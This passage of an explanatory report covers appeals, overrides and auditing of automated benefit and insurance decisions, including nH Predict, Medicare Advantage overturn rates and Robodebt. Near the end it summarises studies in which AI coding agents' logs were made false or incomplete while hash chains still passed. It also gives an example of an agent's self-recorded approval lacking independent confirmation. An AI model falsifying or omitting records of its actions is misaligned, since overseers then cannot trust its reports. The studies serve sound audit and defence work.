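| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same decisions | Review by a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform | 90 days, or 180 for very complex disputes |

Article 86 matters most to people in the part-time worker's position. A reviewer confirmed her refusal, so the agency can argue that the rights attached to solely automated decisions don't apply. It can't use that argument against a claim under Article 86. But Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation, not to an appeal, and it applies only where other EU laws don't already grant the same right. She may also struggle to rely on it before December 2027, when the Act's rules for benefits systems start to apply.

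The Platform Work Directive goes further, requiring a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If a decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The platform must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so workers should check whether their country did so.

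The Digital Services Act covers the largest number of decisions, because platforms remove posts and suspend accounts by the million. The European Commission reported that the outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These disputes are a tiny, self-selected share of platform decisions, so they are weak evidence about moderation in general. But they do suggest that people who appeal beyond the platform's internal complaint process often have a valid case.

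### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In the United States, the best-known dispute about appeals and algorithms concerns Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built a tool called nH Predict. It compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a critic of health insurers but attributes the best-known figures to the lawsuit.

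Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, puts the average Medicare payment for a stay in a skilled nursing facility at $16,000 in 2023. Lokken's estate and other families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care that its contracts covered.

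No court has decided whether that is true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts that federal law ruled out several of the claims. The remaining claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, concern UnitedHealth's statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore more about who decided than about how accurate the software was. UnitedHealth could have breached the contract by letting even an accurate tool replace the doctors, and might not have breached it if doctors used a poor tool but made their own decisions.

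| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care | Allegation. UnitedHealth calls it a "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the court left the question for later |
| Patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed | Allegation in the complaint |
| Staff had a 2023 target to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, and risked discipline if they missed it | Press reports of internal naviHealth documents, as Potter describes them |
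| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019 | Finding of a US Senate investigation, which the court cites. The timing doesn't prove the cause |
| NaviHealth doesn't use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals | UnitedHealth's evidence, which the plaintiffs did not rebut |

If the reports about the 1% target are right, staff had the formal authority to depart from the prediction but a strong reason not to. The order of 9 March 2026 may bring out the facts, because it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations on care after hospital, and on what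 its internal AI Review Board wrote about the tool. It doesn't have to produce the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the software, which fits Stewart's view that people can contest a system without seeing its inner workings. The order also supports Stewart's point about how hard it is to get evidence through the courts, since it came almost 28 months after the complaint, and Lokken had died before his family sued.

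Magistrate Judge Elkins's May timetable, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and sets 6 December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. These dates may have changed, because on 1 September Elkins let UnitedHealth amend its defence, postponed the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

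In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they were promised a review by clinicians and got an algorithm. UnitedHealth wants to rely on a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with its regulator. If the families' theory succeeds, even members who never had a claim denied could be owed money for a human review that didn't take place.

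### How often insurers reverse their own denials

Official figures on Medicare Advantage are better than those for most automated systems, but they cover all denials, whether or not software played a part. Most of the figures concern prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so.

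The most recent figure, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), is lower. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. That figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so the drop doesn't mean that insurers became stricter on appeal or better at the first decision.

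Overturn rates also differ widely between services. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers it reviewed denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials. Insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials, and 97% of those that naviHealth had issued. According to ASHE, a US society for hospital engineering, a companion report found overturn rates of only 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation facilities.

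The 97% figure is evidence about naviHealth's decisions, but it isn't direct evidence about the nH Predict algorithm. The inspector general counted refusals to admit patients, while the lawsuit is about the tool's predictions of how long patients should stay.

The appeal process also affects the overturn rate. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. In two other US programmes without this step, KFF found that insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials (Medicaid managed care) and 43% (the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act). The inspector general has suggested that insurers review an appeal more carefully when they know an outsider will see it next. The three programmes serve different people and cover different services, so this comparison can't settle whether automatic outside review affects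 the rate, but the explanation is plausible and an agency could adopt the same step. Patients get the outside review without having to request it, which matters when so few people appeal even once.

High overturn rates can also result from missing paperwork. A doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal, in which case the insurer was arguably right to refuse the first time. KFF can't separate these cases from mistaken denials because insurers don't have to publish their reasons, or even the number of appeals. An insurer that reports a 0% overturn rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

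### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Because the agency is invented, we know its true error rate. Of the 1,786 refusals, 120 are wrong and 1,666 are right. Suppose 10% of wrongly refused claimants and 2% of rightly refused claimants appeal, and reviewers uphold 80% of appeals from the wrongly refused and 5% from the rightly refused. All figures are illustrative.

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
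|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 120 | 1,666 | 1,786 |
| Appeals | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Successful appeals | 9.6 | 1.7 | 11.3 |

The agency overturns 11.3 of about 45 appealed decisions, or 25%, although only 6.7% of its refusals were wrong. A newspaper that reported the 25% as the error rate would overstate it nearly fourfold. The agency would understate it by citing the 11 decisions it corrected out of 1,786, or 0.6%, because 108 wrongly refused people never appealed.

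In general, let e be the share of refusals that are wrong. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of wrongly and rightly refused people who appeal, and s₁ and s₂ the shares of their appeals that succeed. Then

overturn rate = (e·a₁·s₁ + (1 − e)·a₂·s₂) / (e·a₁ + (1 − e)·a₂).

One of the five quantities is the error rate, and the other four depend on the letters, the form, the help available and the appeal reviewers. The next table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

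| Change from the example above (illustrative) | Appeals | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 25% | 10 | 110 |
| Appealing is easier, and four times as many of both groups do it | 181 | 25% | 38 | 82 |
| A vague letter cuts appeals by wrongly refused people from 10% to 3% | 37 | 12% | 3 | 117 |
| Appeal reviewers uphold only 40% of good appeals | 45 | 14% | 5 | 115 |
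| Twice as many refusals are wrong | 55 | 38% | 19 | 221 |

The easier appeal lets the agency help four times as many people, but its overturn rate doesn't change. Either the vague letter or the careless appeal reviewers cut the rate by about half, which a manager could present to a committee as proof that decisions have improved. Rewarding managers for a low overturn rate therefore gives them an incentive to discourage good appeals.

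In this example, making appeals easier is worth the extra cost. At 45 minutes and €30 each, 181 appeals cost about €5,400 a month instead of €1,400 and take 136 hours, slightly more than one reviewer has. They correct 38 wrong refusals and wrongly reverse about seven correct ones. At €400 per error, the net reduction in errors is worth about €12,700.

The "90% error rate" that people quote for nH Predict is also an overturn rate. If the complaint's figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The error rate would be 0.18% if none of them were and 99.98% if all of them were, and the true figure is presumably somewhere in between.

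Multiplying the appeal rate by the overturn rate is a more careful way to use appeal data. For skilled nursing facilities, 18% times 95% is about 17%, so insurers reversed at least one in six of all their denials. This worrying figure is a minimum for the share of denials that would be reversed if all were reviewed, including those where the doctor had merely forgotten a document. But a low result does not show that errors are rare. At the agency, the same calculation gives 0.6%, while the true error rate is 6.7%.

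The ICO advises deployers to monitor the outcomes of human reviews, because reviewers who regularly change decisions may have found a fault in the system. This is sensible when the rate of changed decisions is high, but a low rate is harder to interpret. It could mean that the software works well, that the appeal reviewers defer to it, or that the people with the best cases gave up after reading the refusal letter. To tell these apart, the agency has to re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

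## Using overrides and appeals to correct the system

The agency paid the part-time worker on 4 December, but its software still applies income rule 7, so next month it will refuse other people because of their leave pay. An override or a successful appeal can lead to a change at any of five levels.

| What changes | Example at the agency | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One case | Pay the part-time worker | Everyone else with the same fault stays refused |
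| All cases with the same fault | Reopen other refusals caused by one-off payments | The agency can't find them if its records omit the source of each income figure |
| A rule or threshold | Ask for a payslip when the incomes differ | The new rule causes errors elsewhere |
| The training data | Correct the incomes in old claims and retrain the model | The model learns the reviewers' mistakes |
| Whether the system runs | Stop automatic refusals when incomes conflict | Claims pile up |

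A change at the wrong level can appear to work. Lowering the approval threshold to 0.30 would help the part-time worker, but the software would still refuse a claimant whose larger leave payment brought her score down to 0.01, and it would approve many people with scores between 0.30 and 0.50 who don't qualify. Retraining the model on the part-time worker's claim as stored could also do harm, because the record pairs an income of €1,650 with the answer "qualifies". The model would learn that people who really earn €1,650 a month should get the benefit.

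For the most serious faults, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets the people supervising a system halt all of it without fear of reprisal. A full stop would leave the agency with 10,000 claims a month to decide by hand. Holding back only the refusals with conflicting incomes until a reviewer has seen a payslip would be easier, but programmers have to build that option in advance.

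### From one appeal to a tested change

To find the cause of an error, the agency reruns the claim and changes one thing at a time. The part-time worker's score is 0.78 with €900 in the income field, so the fault lies in the income figure or the rule that selected it. If the score had stayed below 0.50, the model or the threshold would be the likely cause. If the facts were right and the software applied the rule correctly but the outcome was still unlawful, the agency would have to change the rule, since retraining the model wouldn't help. An error can also have two causes. R-17 confirmed this refusal without asking for a payslip, so the reviewers' guidance needs attention as well as the software. The EDPS recommends a fixed procedure for this analysis and wants failures to lead to a review of the system rather than a search for someone to blame.

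The agency then counts the cases. Suppose it searches a month's decision records and finds 150 refusals that reviewers confirmed and in which rule 7 selected the tax figure. It asks those claimants for payslips, and in 30 cases the difference turns out to be a one-off payment (all figures for the agency are illustrative). Those 30 cases are a quarter of the 120 wrong refusals that remain after review, and they all result from one line of code.

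Programmers draft a new rule that excludes one-off payments from regular income and run it on all 150 refusals. It approves 38, including the 30 wrongly refused claims they meant to fix. The other eight claimants received an annual bonus, which their payslips call a "one-off payment" but the law counts as income. Testing the rule only on the part-time worker's claim would not have revealed this problem. The programmers narrow the definition and run the test again, adding claims they didn't use when drafting the rule.

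Someone other than the programmer who wrote the change should approve its release. The agency gives the rule a new version number, records which appeal prompted it, and keeps the old version in case it needs to be restored. For the first month, the old rule can run in the background while a reviewer checks every claim where the two versions give different results. The repair entry in the part-time worker's decision record should stay open until the agency has also dealt with the earlier refusals.

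### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme continued for years while a tribunal set aside its debts one by one. The Department of Human Services used the scheme to find welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. Entitlement depended on actual income in each fortnight, but the department often had only the total an employer had reported to the tax office for a longer period. It divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

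Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$650 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight she was out of work. The department raised a debt if a recipient didn't reply to its letter or if it didn't accept the explanation. The scheme initially targeted 866,857 possible overpayments, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Self Employed Australia's collection of passages from the official inquiry.

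The department had evidence against the method before the scheme began. Its analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. In a pilot in May and June 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond, so most debts would probably be based on averaging alone. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department but decided not to send it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, but neither attempt succeeded.

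People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. The inquiry counted 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging, and about 114 that accepted it (cited in Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). In March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, held that averaging could not prove a debt and was unlawful. Carney had sent the department legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not answer two of the questions.

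The department's lawyers found no grounds for appealing against Carney's decision, and the department did not challenge any other adverse first-level decision. It also did not mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases. It kept averaging other people's incomes and justified this by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, but it usually published those made at the next level, so an appeal would have drawn attention to the problem. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

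The 431 decisions are 79% of those that took a position, but the department was wrong to decide the matter by counting decisions. If a tribunal member finds that a rule is unlawful, the reasoning applies to everyone whose case depends on that rule. The department had to defeat the argument on appeal or stop using the method. An appeal about a model's prediction is different, because a single error proves little about other cases. Since the count runs to 2022, the department may not have had all 431 decisions while the scheme was running, but it had Carney's for 32 months before it stopped averaging.

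The public figures don't show how accurate the scheme was. The department said that about 80% of the letters it sent from July to December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics described the remainder as a 20% error rate. Neither figure measures errors, because the department could raise a debt when somebody failed to reply, so a person who never opened the letter counted as a success. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that the tribunal set aside 960 debt decisions out of 2,699 appeals in the year to March 2017. That figure covers all welfare debts, including those that didn't involve averaging, but leaves out people who didn't appeal.

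In 2017 the minister responsible had staff carry out a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This put a person back into the process who still had to apply the unlawful method. The scheme ended only after the government received an opinion on it from its senior lawyer, the Solicitor-General, on 24 September 2019. The minister did not learn of it until 29 October. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging, and it closed the scheme on 30 June 2020. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

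### Getting appeal decisions to the people who can change the rule

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior officials. It recommended creating such a system, publishing significant decisions, and giving frontline staff a better way to report problems.

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. As Kyrou describes the law, the new tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems and can send an important case to a senior panel. The new tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing, and must publish decisions with significant legal or policy consequences. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal, believes it would have dealt with Robodebt by March 2017 with these powers. That may be optimistic, and Kyrou concedes that the department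 could have avoided a panel decision by offering to settle.

Agencies can easily overlook appeals that settle, because these cases produce no judgment to read. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four Australian agencies and found that they could make better use of data on appeals, particularly those that settled. It recommends quarterly reports to senior executives on overturn rates, withdrawal rates, and themes in tribunal decisions and settlements.

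The benefits agency hears only about 45 appeals a month, so it can record a cause for every one it upholds. When an appellant argues that a rule is unlawful, a quarterly report is too slow. The argument should go to the head of claims within days, even if the appeal fails for another reason. The head of claims should reply in writing with either a decision to change the rule or a legal argument for keeping it.

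### When to reopen past decisions

After repairing rule 7, the agency still has to deal with the people the old rule harmed. If the rule was in force for a year, it contributed to about 1,800 confirmed refusals, of which about 360 were wrong. About 29 of those 360 claimants have already won an appeal, which leaves 331. Asking for a payslip and reviewing a claim takes 17 minutes and costs about €11, so reopening all 1,800 claims would cost €20,400, or €62 for each remaining error if the payslips settle every case. This is far below the €400 the agency assumes an error costs.

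It would also take 510 hours, more than the four reviewers work in a month. The agency could hire temporary staff and begin with claimants who have no other income. It shouldn't wait for people to appeal, since most of them don't know the rule was at fault.

A faulty model is harder to deal with because no single line in the records identifies the cases it got wrong. The agency can run old claims through the repaired model and have people re-examine those whose outcome changes. It shouldn't reverse the old decisions automatically, because the repaired model makes mistakes too.

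Wrong approvals need different treatment. Under Robodebt, people were asked to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although they had no reason to expect this when they claimed. An agency that made the mistake should have to prove any overpayment, and correcting only future payments would often be fairer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials generally not recover a debt while the person disputes it.

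An agency that agrees to reopen cases may still disagree with a tribunal about how to recalculate them. In August 2024 the tribunal ruled on income apportionment, another method of allocating earnings to benefit periods. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Department of Social Services announced in October 2024 that it would review affected debts using its own interpretation of the law instead of the tribunal's.

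### Why overrides and appeals make poor training data

Reviewers produce thousands of decisions, but some may be unsuitable for retraining the model. The EDPS checklist includes using feedback from affected people to retrain or update a system, but it doesn't discuss how unrepresentative that feedback may be.

Reviewers also make mistakes. At a catch rate of 60%, the agency's reviewers change 214 of 2,000 refusals. A programmer who treats their decisions as correct would estimate that 10.7% of refusals were wrong, when the true figure is 15%. If the catch rate fell to 20%, reviewers would change 94 refusals and the estimate would fall to 4.7%. Of the reviewers' 2,000 decisions, 274 would then be wrong, almost as many as the 300 errors in the software's original output. A model trained on these decisions would mostly learn to repeat those of the old model.

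Appeals come from an even less representative group. If the agency treated its 45 appeals as a random sample of the 1,786 confirmed refusals, each appeal would stand for about 40 refusals, and the agency would estimate about 440 errors from the 11 successful appeals instead of the true 120. The estimate is too high because wrongly refused claimants are five times as likely to appeal as correctly refused ones. If some groups rarely appeal because they can't understand the letter, the model will get little data on the errors that affect them.

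Often the agency never learns whether one kind of decision, such as a refusal, was correct, because the decision itself determines whether the outcome can be observed. This is called the selective labels problem. For example, a lender sees whether approved applicants repay their loans, but can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Overrides don't solve this problem and can make it worse. For example, in 100 claims the form might give an income of €900 and the tax file €1,650. Reviewers approve 20 of them after seeing payslips that show leave pay, and all 20 claimants qualify. The agency refuses the other 80, of whom ten also qualify but never send a payslip. Later checks cover only people who receive the benefit, so the training data includes only the 20 approved claimants from this group. The data includes their tax figures but not their payslips, so the model learns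 that everyone with a tax-file income of €1,650 qualifies, when the true share is 30%.

### Random audits and weighting

A random audit sample avoids much of this bias. Suppose the agency re-examines 400 of the month's 8,000 approvals. At the normal €8 a review, this costs €3,200. If the auditors find 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021,

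or about 2 percentage points either way. The month's approvals therefore probably include between 240 and 560 errors. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases and cost €12,800. The agency could instead combine a year of monthly samples, which would reduce the margin to about 0.6 points if the error rate stayed the same.

The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. But the precision of the estimated error rate depends mainly on the number of cases audited, not the percentage. At 10%, an office that makes 300 decisions a month would audit 30, and if 5% of its decisions were wrong, it would expect to find one or two errors.

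The calculation also assumes that the auditors are right. If they made mistakes at the same rate as the agency's ordinary reviewers, they would correctly identify 12 of the 20 wrong approvals and wrongly object to about eight of the 380 right ones. They would still report about 20 errors, but only by coincidence. If all 400 approvals were right, they would still report eight. An agency that knows its auditors' catch rate d and false override rate f can correct the estimate with

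true error rate = (reported error rate − f) / (d − f).

This corrects the total but doesn't show which findings are wrong, so the results would still be poor training data. Auditors need permission to request documents and more time per case than ordinary reviewers. At 45 minutes a case, the sample of 400 would cost €12,000.

If the agency audits cases purely at random, most of this money goes to checking approvals that are almost certainly right. The agency can audit more often where it expects errors, as long as it corrects for this by giving each audited case a weight of 1 divided by its probability of selection. For example, an audited case that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five cases.

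Suppose the auditors examine 200 of the 1,000 uncertain approvals and 200 of the 7,000 confident ones.

| Approvals (illustrative) | Chance of selection | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uncertain | 1 in 5 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| 7,000 confident | 1 in 35 | 35 | 4 | 140 |
| Total | – | – | 54 | 390 |

The weighted estimate is 390 errors in 8,000 cases, or 4.9%, whereas the unweighted sample, with 54 errors in 400 cases, would suggest 13.5%. The weighted estimate is only slightly more precise than one from a simple random sample, but the auditors have 54 errors to learn from instead of 20. Programmers can use the same weights in training so that the uncertain cases don't dominate the model.

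Weighting works only if every case had some chance of being selected and the agency knows that chance. It knows this for an audit because it set the probabilities itself. For appeals it would have to guess, and a claimant's chance of appealing depends partly on whether the refusal was wrong, which is what the agency is trying to find out. If it instead audits a random sample of 200 refusals that nobody appealed, it should find about 12 errors, and it can pay the people affected.

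No document shows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, a lender would have to grant loans to a small random share of the people it normally refuses, and accept that they might default more often than its other borrowers.

### Turning repeated corrections into checks

Some recent designs use reviewers' corrections without retraining a model. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a log that pairs each output with the reviewer's edit, so developers can turn recurring edits into automatic checks. For example, if translators keep correcting the same term, the software can check for it before a person sees the text.

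The team also used records of past decisions to test rules that let some outputs skip human review. For software code, one rule skipped review if a change affected only documentation. Together with the reuse of earlier decisions on identical cases, this rule avoided 8.5% of reviews, and the result differed from the reviewer's decision in only about 1% of those. A rule for short, low-risk translations did much worse, differing from the human decision in about 63% of the additional cases it skipped. The translations had passed automatic checks on terminology and structure, but people had changed awkward phrasing and word order, which the checks didn't cover.

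A translator may polish a sentence that was already acceptable, so disagreement doesn't always mean error. But the rule clearly didn't reproduce what reviewers did. Bindschaedler and colleagues would require every such rule to specify which cases it covers, what its checks can miss and how to reverse it. They don't consider frequent agreement between reviewers and software enough to justify skipping review.

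That restriction matters at the benefits agency. Reviewers who confirm 99% of refusals with conflicting incomes may have got used to trusting the tax file. If a programmer concluded from that figure that nobody needs to look at these refusals, the new rule would make the reviewers' habit permanent and remove the people who might notice it. A check that adds a question is much safer. If the software holds a refusal until somebody requests a payslip, a mistake adds a few minutes of work and some delay.

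Akhtar and Freeman address a less visible way for mistakes to spread, when AI agents look up and follow earlier decisions. They propose that only verified decisions should become precedents, and that the system should record who promoted each one. If a reviewer later withdraws a precedent, the system flags every decision that relied on it. An agency with this feature could quickly find the cases to reopen after a bad ruling on leave pay. The scheme is still only a proposal. Their demonstration software doesn't add verified decisions to its library, and they have not measured the effect on accuracy or workload.

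Repairing the system also changes the reviewers' job. The EDPS advises reassessing human oversight whenever the system changes, because earlier training may no longer apply. Before the repair of rule 7, 30 of the 150 confirmed refusals based on the tax figure were wrong, so good reviewers learned to distrust it. After the repair, about 120 such refusals remain each month, and nearly all are right. If reviewers still overrode 10% of them out of habit, they would add 12 errors a month, at a cost of €4,800. The agency should brief reviewers before it releases the new rule, using old claims to show which conflicts the software now resolves and which a person must still resolve.

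## Proving that human oversight happened and works

After the agency repairs income rule 7, a parliamentary committee asks it to prove that people oversee its software. The agency replies that nobody has altered its records, that a person reviewed every refusal, and that these reviews improve its decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agency can keep intact records of careless reviews, and even a careful reviewer can replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

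### Showing that nobody altered the record

Suppose a manager hears about the part-time worker's appeal and opens the record of the decision. R-17's reason, "Income too high", looks weak, so the manager replaces it with "Claimant could not explain the extra €750". A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect such a change.

These logs use a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same code, a changed comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. The agency can use it to build a hash chain:

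1. It joins a fixed starting value to the first record, the software's refusal, and hashes them together to get h₁.
2. It joins h₁ to the second record, R-17's review, and hashes them to get h₂.
3. It joins h₂ to the third record, the letter, to get h₃, and continues in this way.

In general, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ), where rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". If the manager rewrites R-17's reason, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets a different h₂ and a different value for every later hash.

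A manager with access to the storage could alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, and the forged chain would pass the check. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for hash-chained logs, recommends publishing the latest hash through an independent service to prevent this, although its own software doesn't do so yet.

Checking one record against the end of a chain also takes a lot of data, because the auditor has to recalculate every later link and needs other claimants' records to do it. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four records, it works as follows:

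1. The agency hashes each record to get a, b, c and d.
2. It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd.
3. It hashes ab and cd together to get a single code, the root.

To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, the agency gives the auditor that record along with d and ab. The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines it with d to get cd, and combines that with ab. If the result matches the root that the agency lodged earlier, the record has not changed since then.

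This inclusion proof needs one more hash each time the number of records doubles. A month's 10,000 records lie between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384), so a proof takes about 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The records fill about half a gigabyte. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It also defines a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that the agency could use to show that it made its November tree only by adding records to its October tree.

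Someone outside the agency, such as a regulator or the national audit office, has to hold the root. Otherwise the agency could change a record, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the old one. If it lodges a root every evening, it can still change anything it has written since the previous evening. It could also keep two trees and give different roots to different people, which Laurie and colleagues accept could happen with their own logs. The people who hold the roots therefore need to compare them.

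An internet standard from March 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), describes a more formal arrangement in which an outside service registers signed statements and returns receipts, much as a notary would. The standard is for software suppliers, but an agency could print a similar receipt code on each refusal letter, giving the claimant evidence of what the record contained that day.

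*Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses a provider approved under EU law to timestamp the roots. Under eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic trust services, a court then presumes that the roots are intact unless someone shows otherwise. The design also stores hashes in place of some sensitive values. An agency that does this can delete a payslip when its retention period ends without breaking the chain, as long as it added a random value before hashing so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash.

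### Entries that were false or missing from the start

A hash protects a false record as well as a true one. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a program that has a language model write code, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs the records left out the model's reply, and in another 14 they included a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

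Missing entries at the end of a chain are just as hard to notice. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that rules on whether AI agents may act and saves each ruling before sending it. Across 70 runs with deliberate crashes, frozen servers and full disks, every ruling it sent was in the record. Shaw then let the database confirm entries before writing them to disk. Crashes erased the records of seven rulings that users had already received, but every chain still passed the check because only entries at the end were missing.

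Saving first slows a system down, but the delay is small for a benefits agency. On one laptop, Shaw's system typically handled 58.5 rulings a second for a single customer, so it could record the agency's 10,000 monthly rulings in about three minutes. During a database failure, the agency would have to hold back its decisions, but a benefit claim can usually wait an hour.

Even a complete log of decisions doesn't show what happened after they were made. In Shaw's tests, 287 recorded rulings never reached the user. Similarly, the 3 December approval in the part-time worker's record doesn't prove that she received any money. An auditor needs the bank's records to establish that.

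Dai and colleagues recommend having a second, independent writer keep a record. They logged the messages between program and model separately, then checked this log and the program's own record against each other. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also exposed a fault nobody had planted in SWE-agent, another coding program, whose saved records lacked some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 runs.

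The company that prints the agency's letters, the bank that makes its payments and the tax authority that answers its queries already keep their own records of these transactions. If the printer sent 2,000 refusals and the agency has 1,950 reviews on file, 50 reviews are missing. *Mandato* claims that auditors can verify completeness without trusting the operator. This is true only if they also have a record like the printer's, because the tree covers only the entries the operator put into it.

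### Showing that a person reviewed the case

"An official reviews every refusal" is too vague to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would have the agency specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The agency might then state, "For every refusal letter sent in November 2026, a reviewer with authority to approve the claim completed a review under version 5 of our procedure before the letter went out."

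The claim that every letter was reviewed is false if even one letter has no review in a log that is complete for the period. To support the claim, an auditor has to match every letter on the printer's list to a review. If a server failure has destroyed a day of review records, the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true. Zhao would report the lost log separately, because a missing record doesn't prove that no review took place.

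The only record of an approval shouldn't come from the person or program that took the action. In Zhao's invented example, an AI agent emails a document to a journalist, and the agent's chat window contains the user's confirmation. The server that issues permissions has no matching confirmation, so the email breaks the firm's policy. If the benefits agency uses an agent to draft and send letters, "approved by R-17" in that agent's log needs a matching entry from the staff login system.

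An auditor then has to judge whether the matched reviews were genuine. Review times can expose only those done implausibly fast. The document server can list the files each reviewer opened, and a reviewer's failure to open the tax file in a dispute about income is stronger evidence of an inadequate review than a short review time. However, the list omits anything the screen displayed automatically. Written reasons may not show that a review was genuine, because they can be copied or drafted by a language model that was not given the evidence.

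These sources are more useful together. If a reviewer writes "payslip confirms regular income" and the server has no record of anyone opening the payslip, the auditor has found a false reason without having to guess whether the reviewer was paying attention. R-17's review would pass the simpler tests and fail only when the auditor asks which document explains the difference between the two incomes. Even then, no log can establish what the reviewer understood, as Zhao says of approvals in general.

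Override rates are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread. The share of outputs that reviewers change is

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f,

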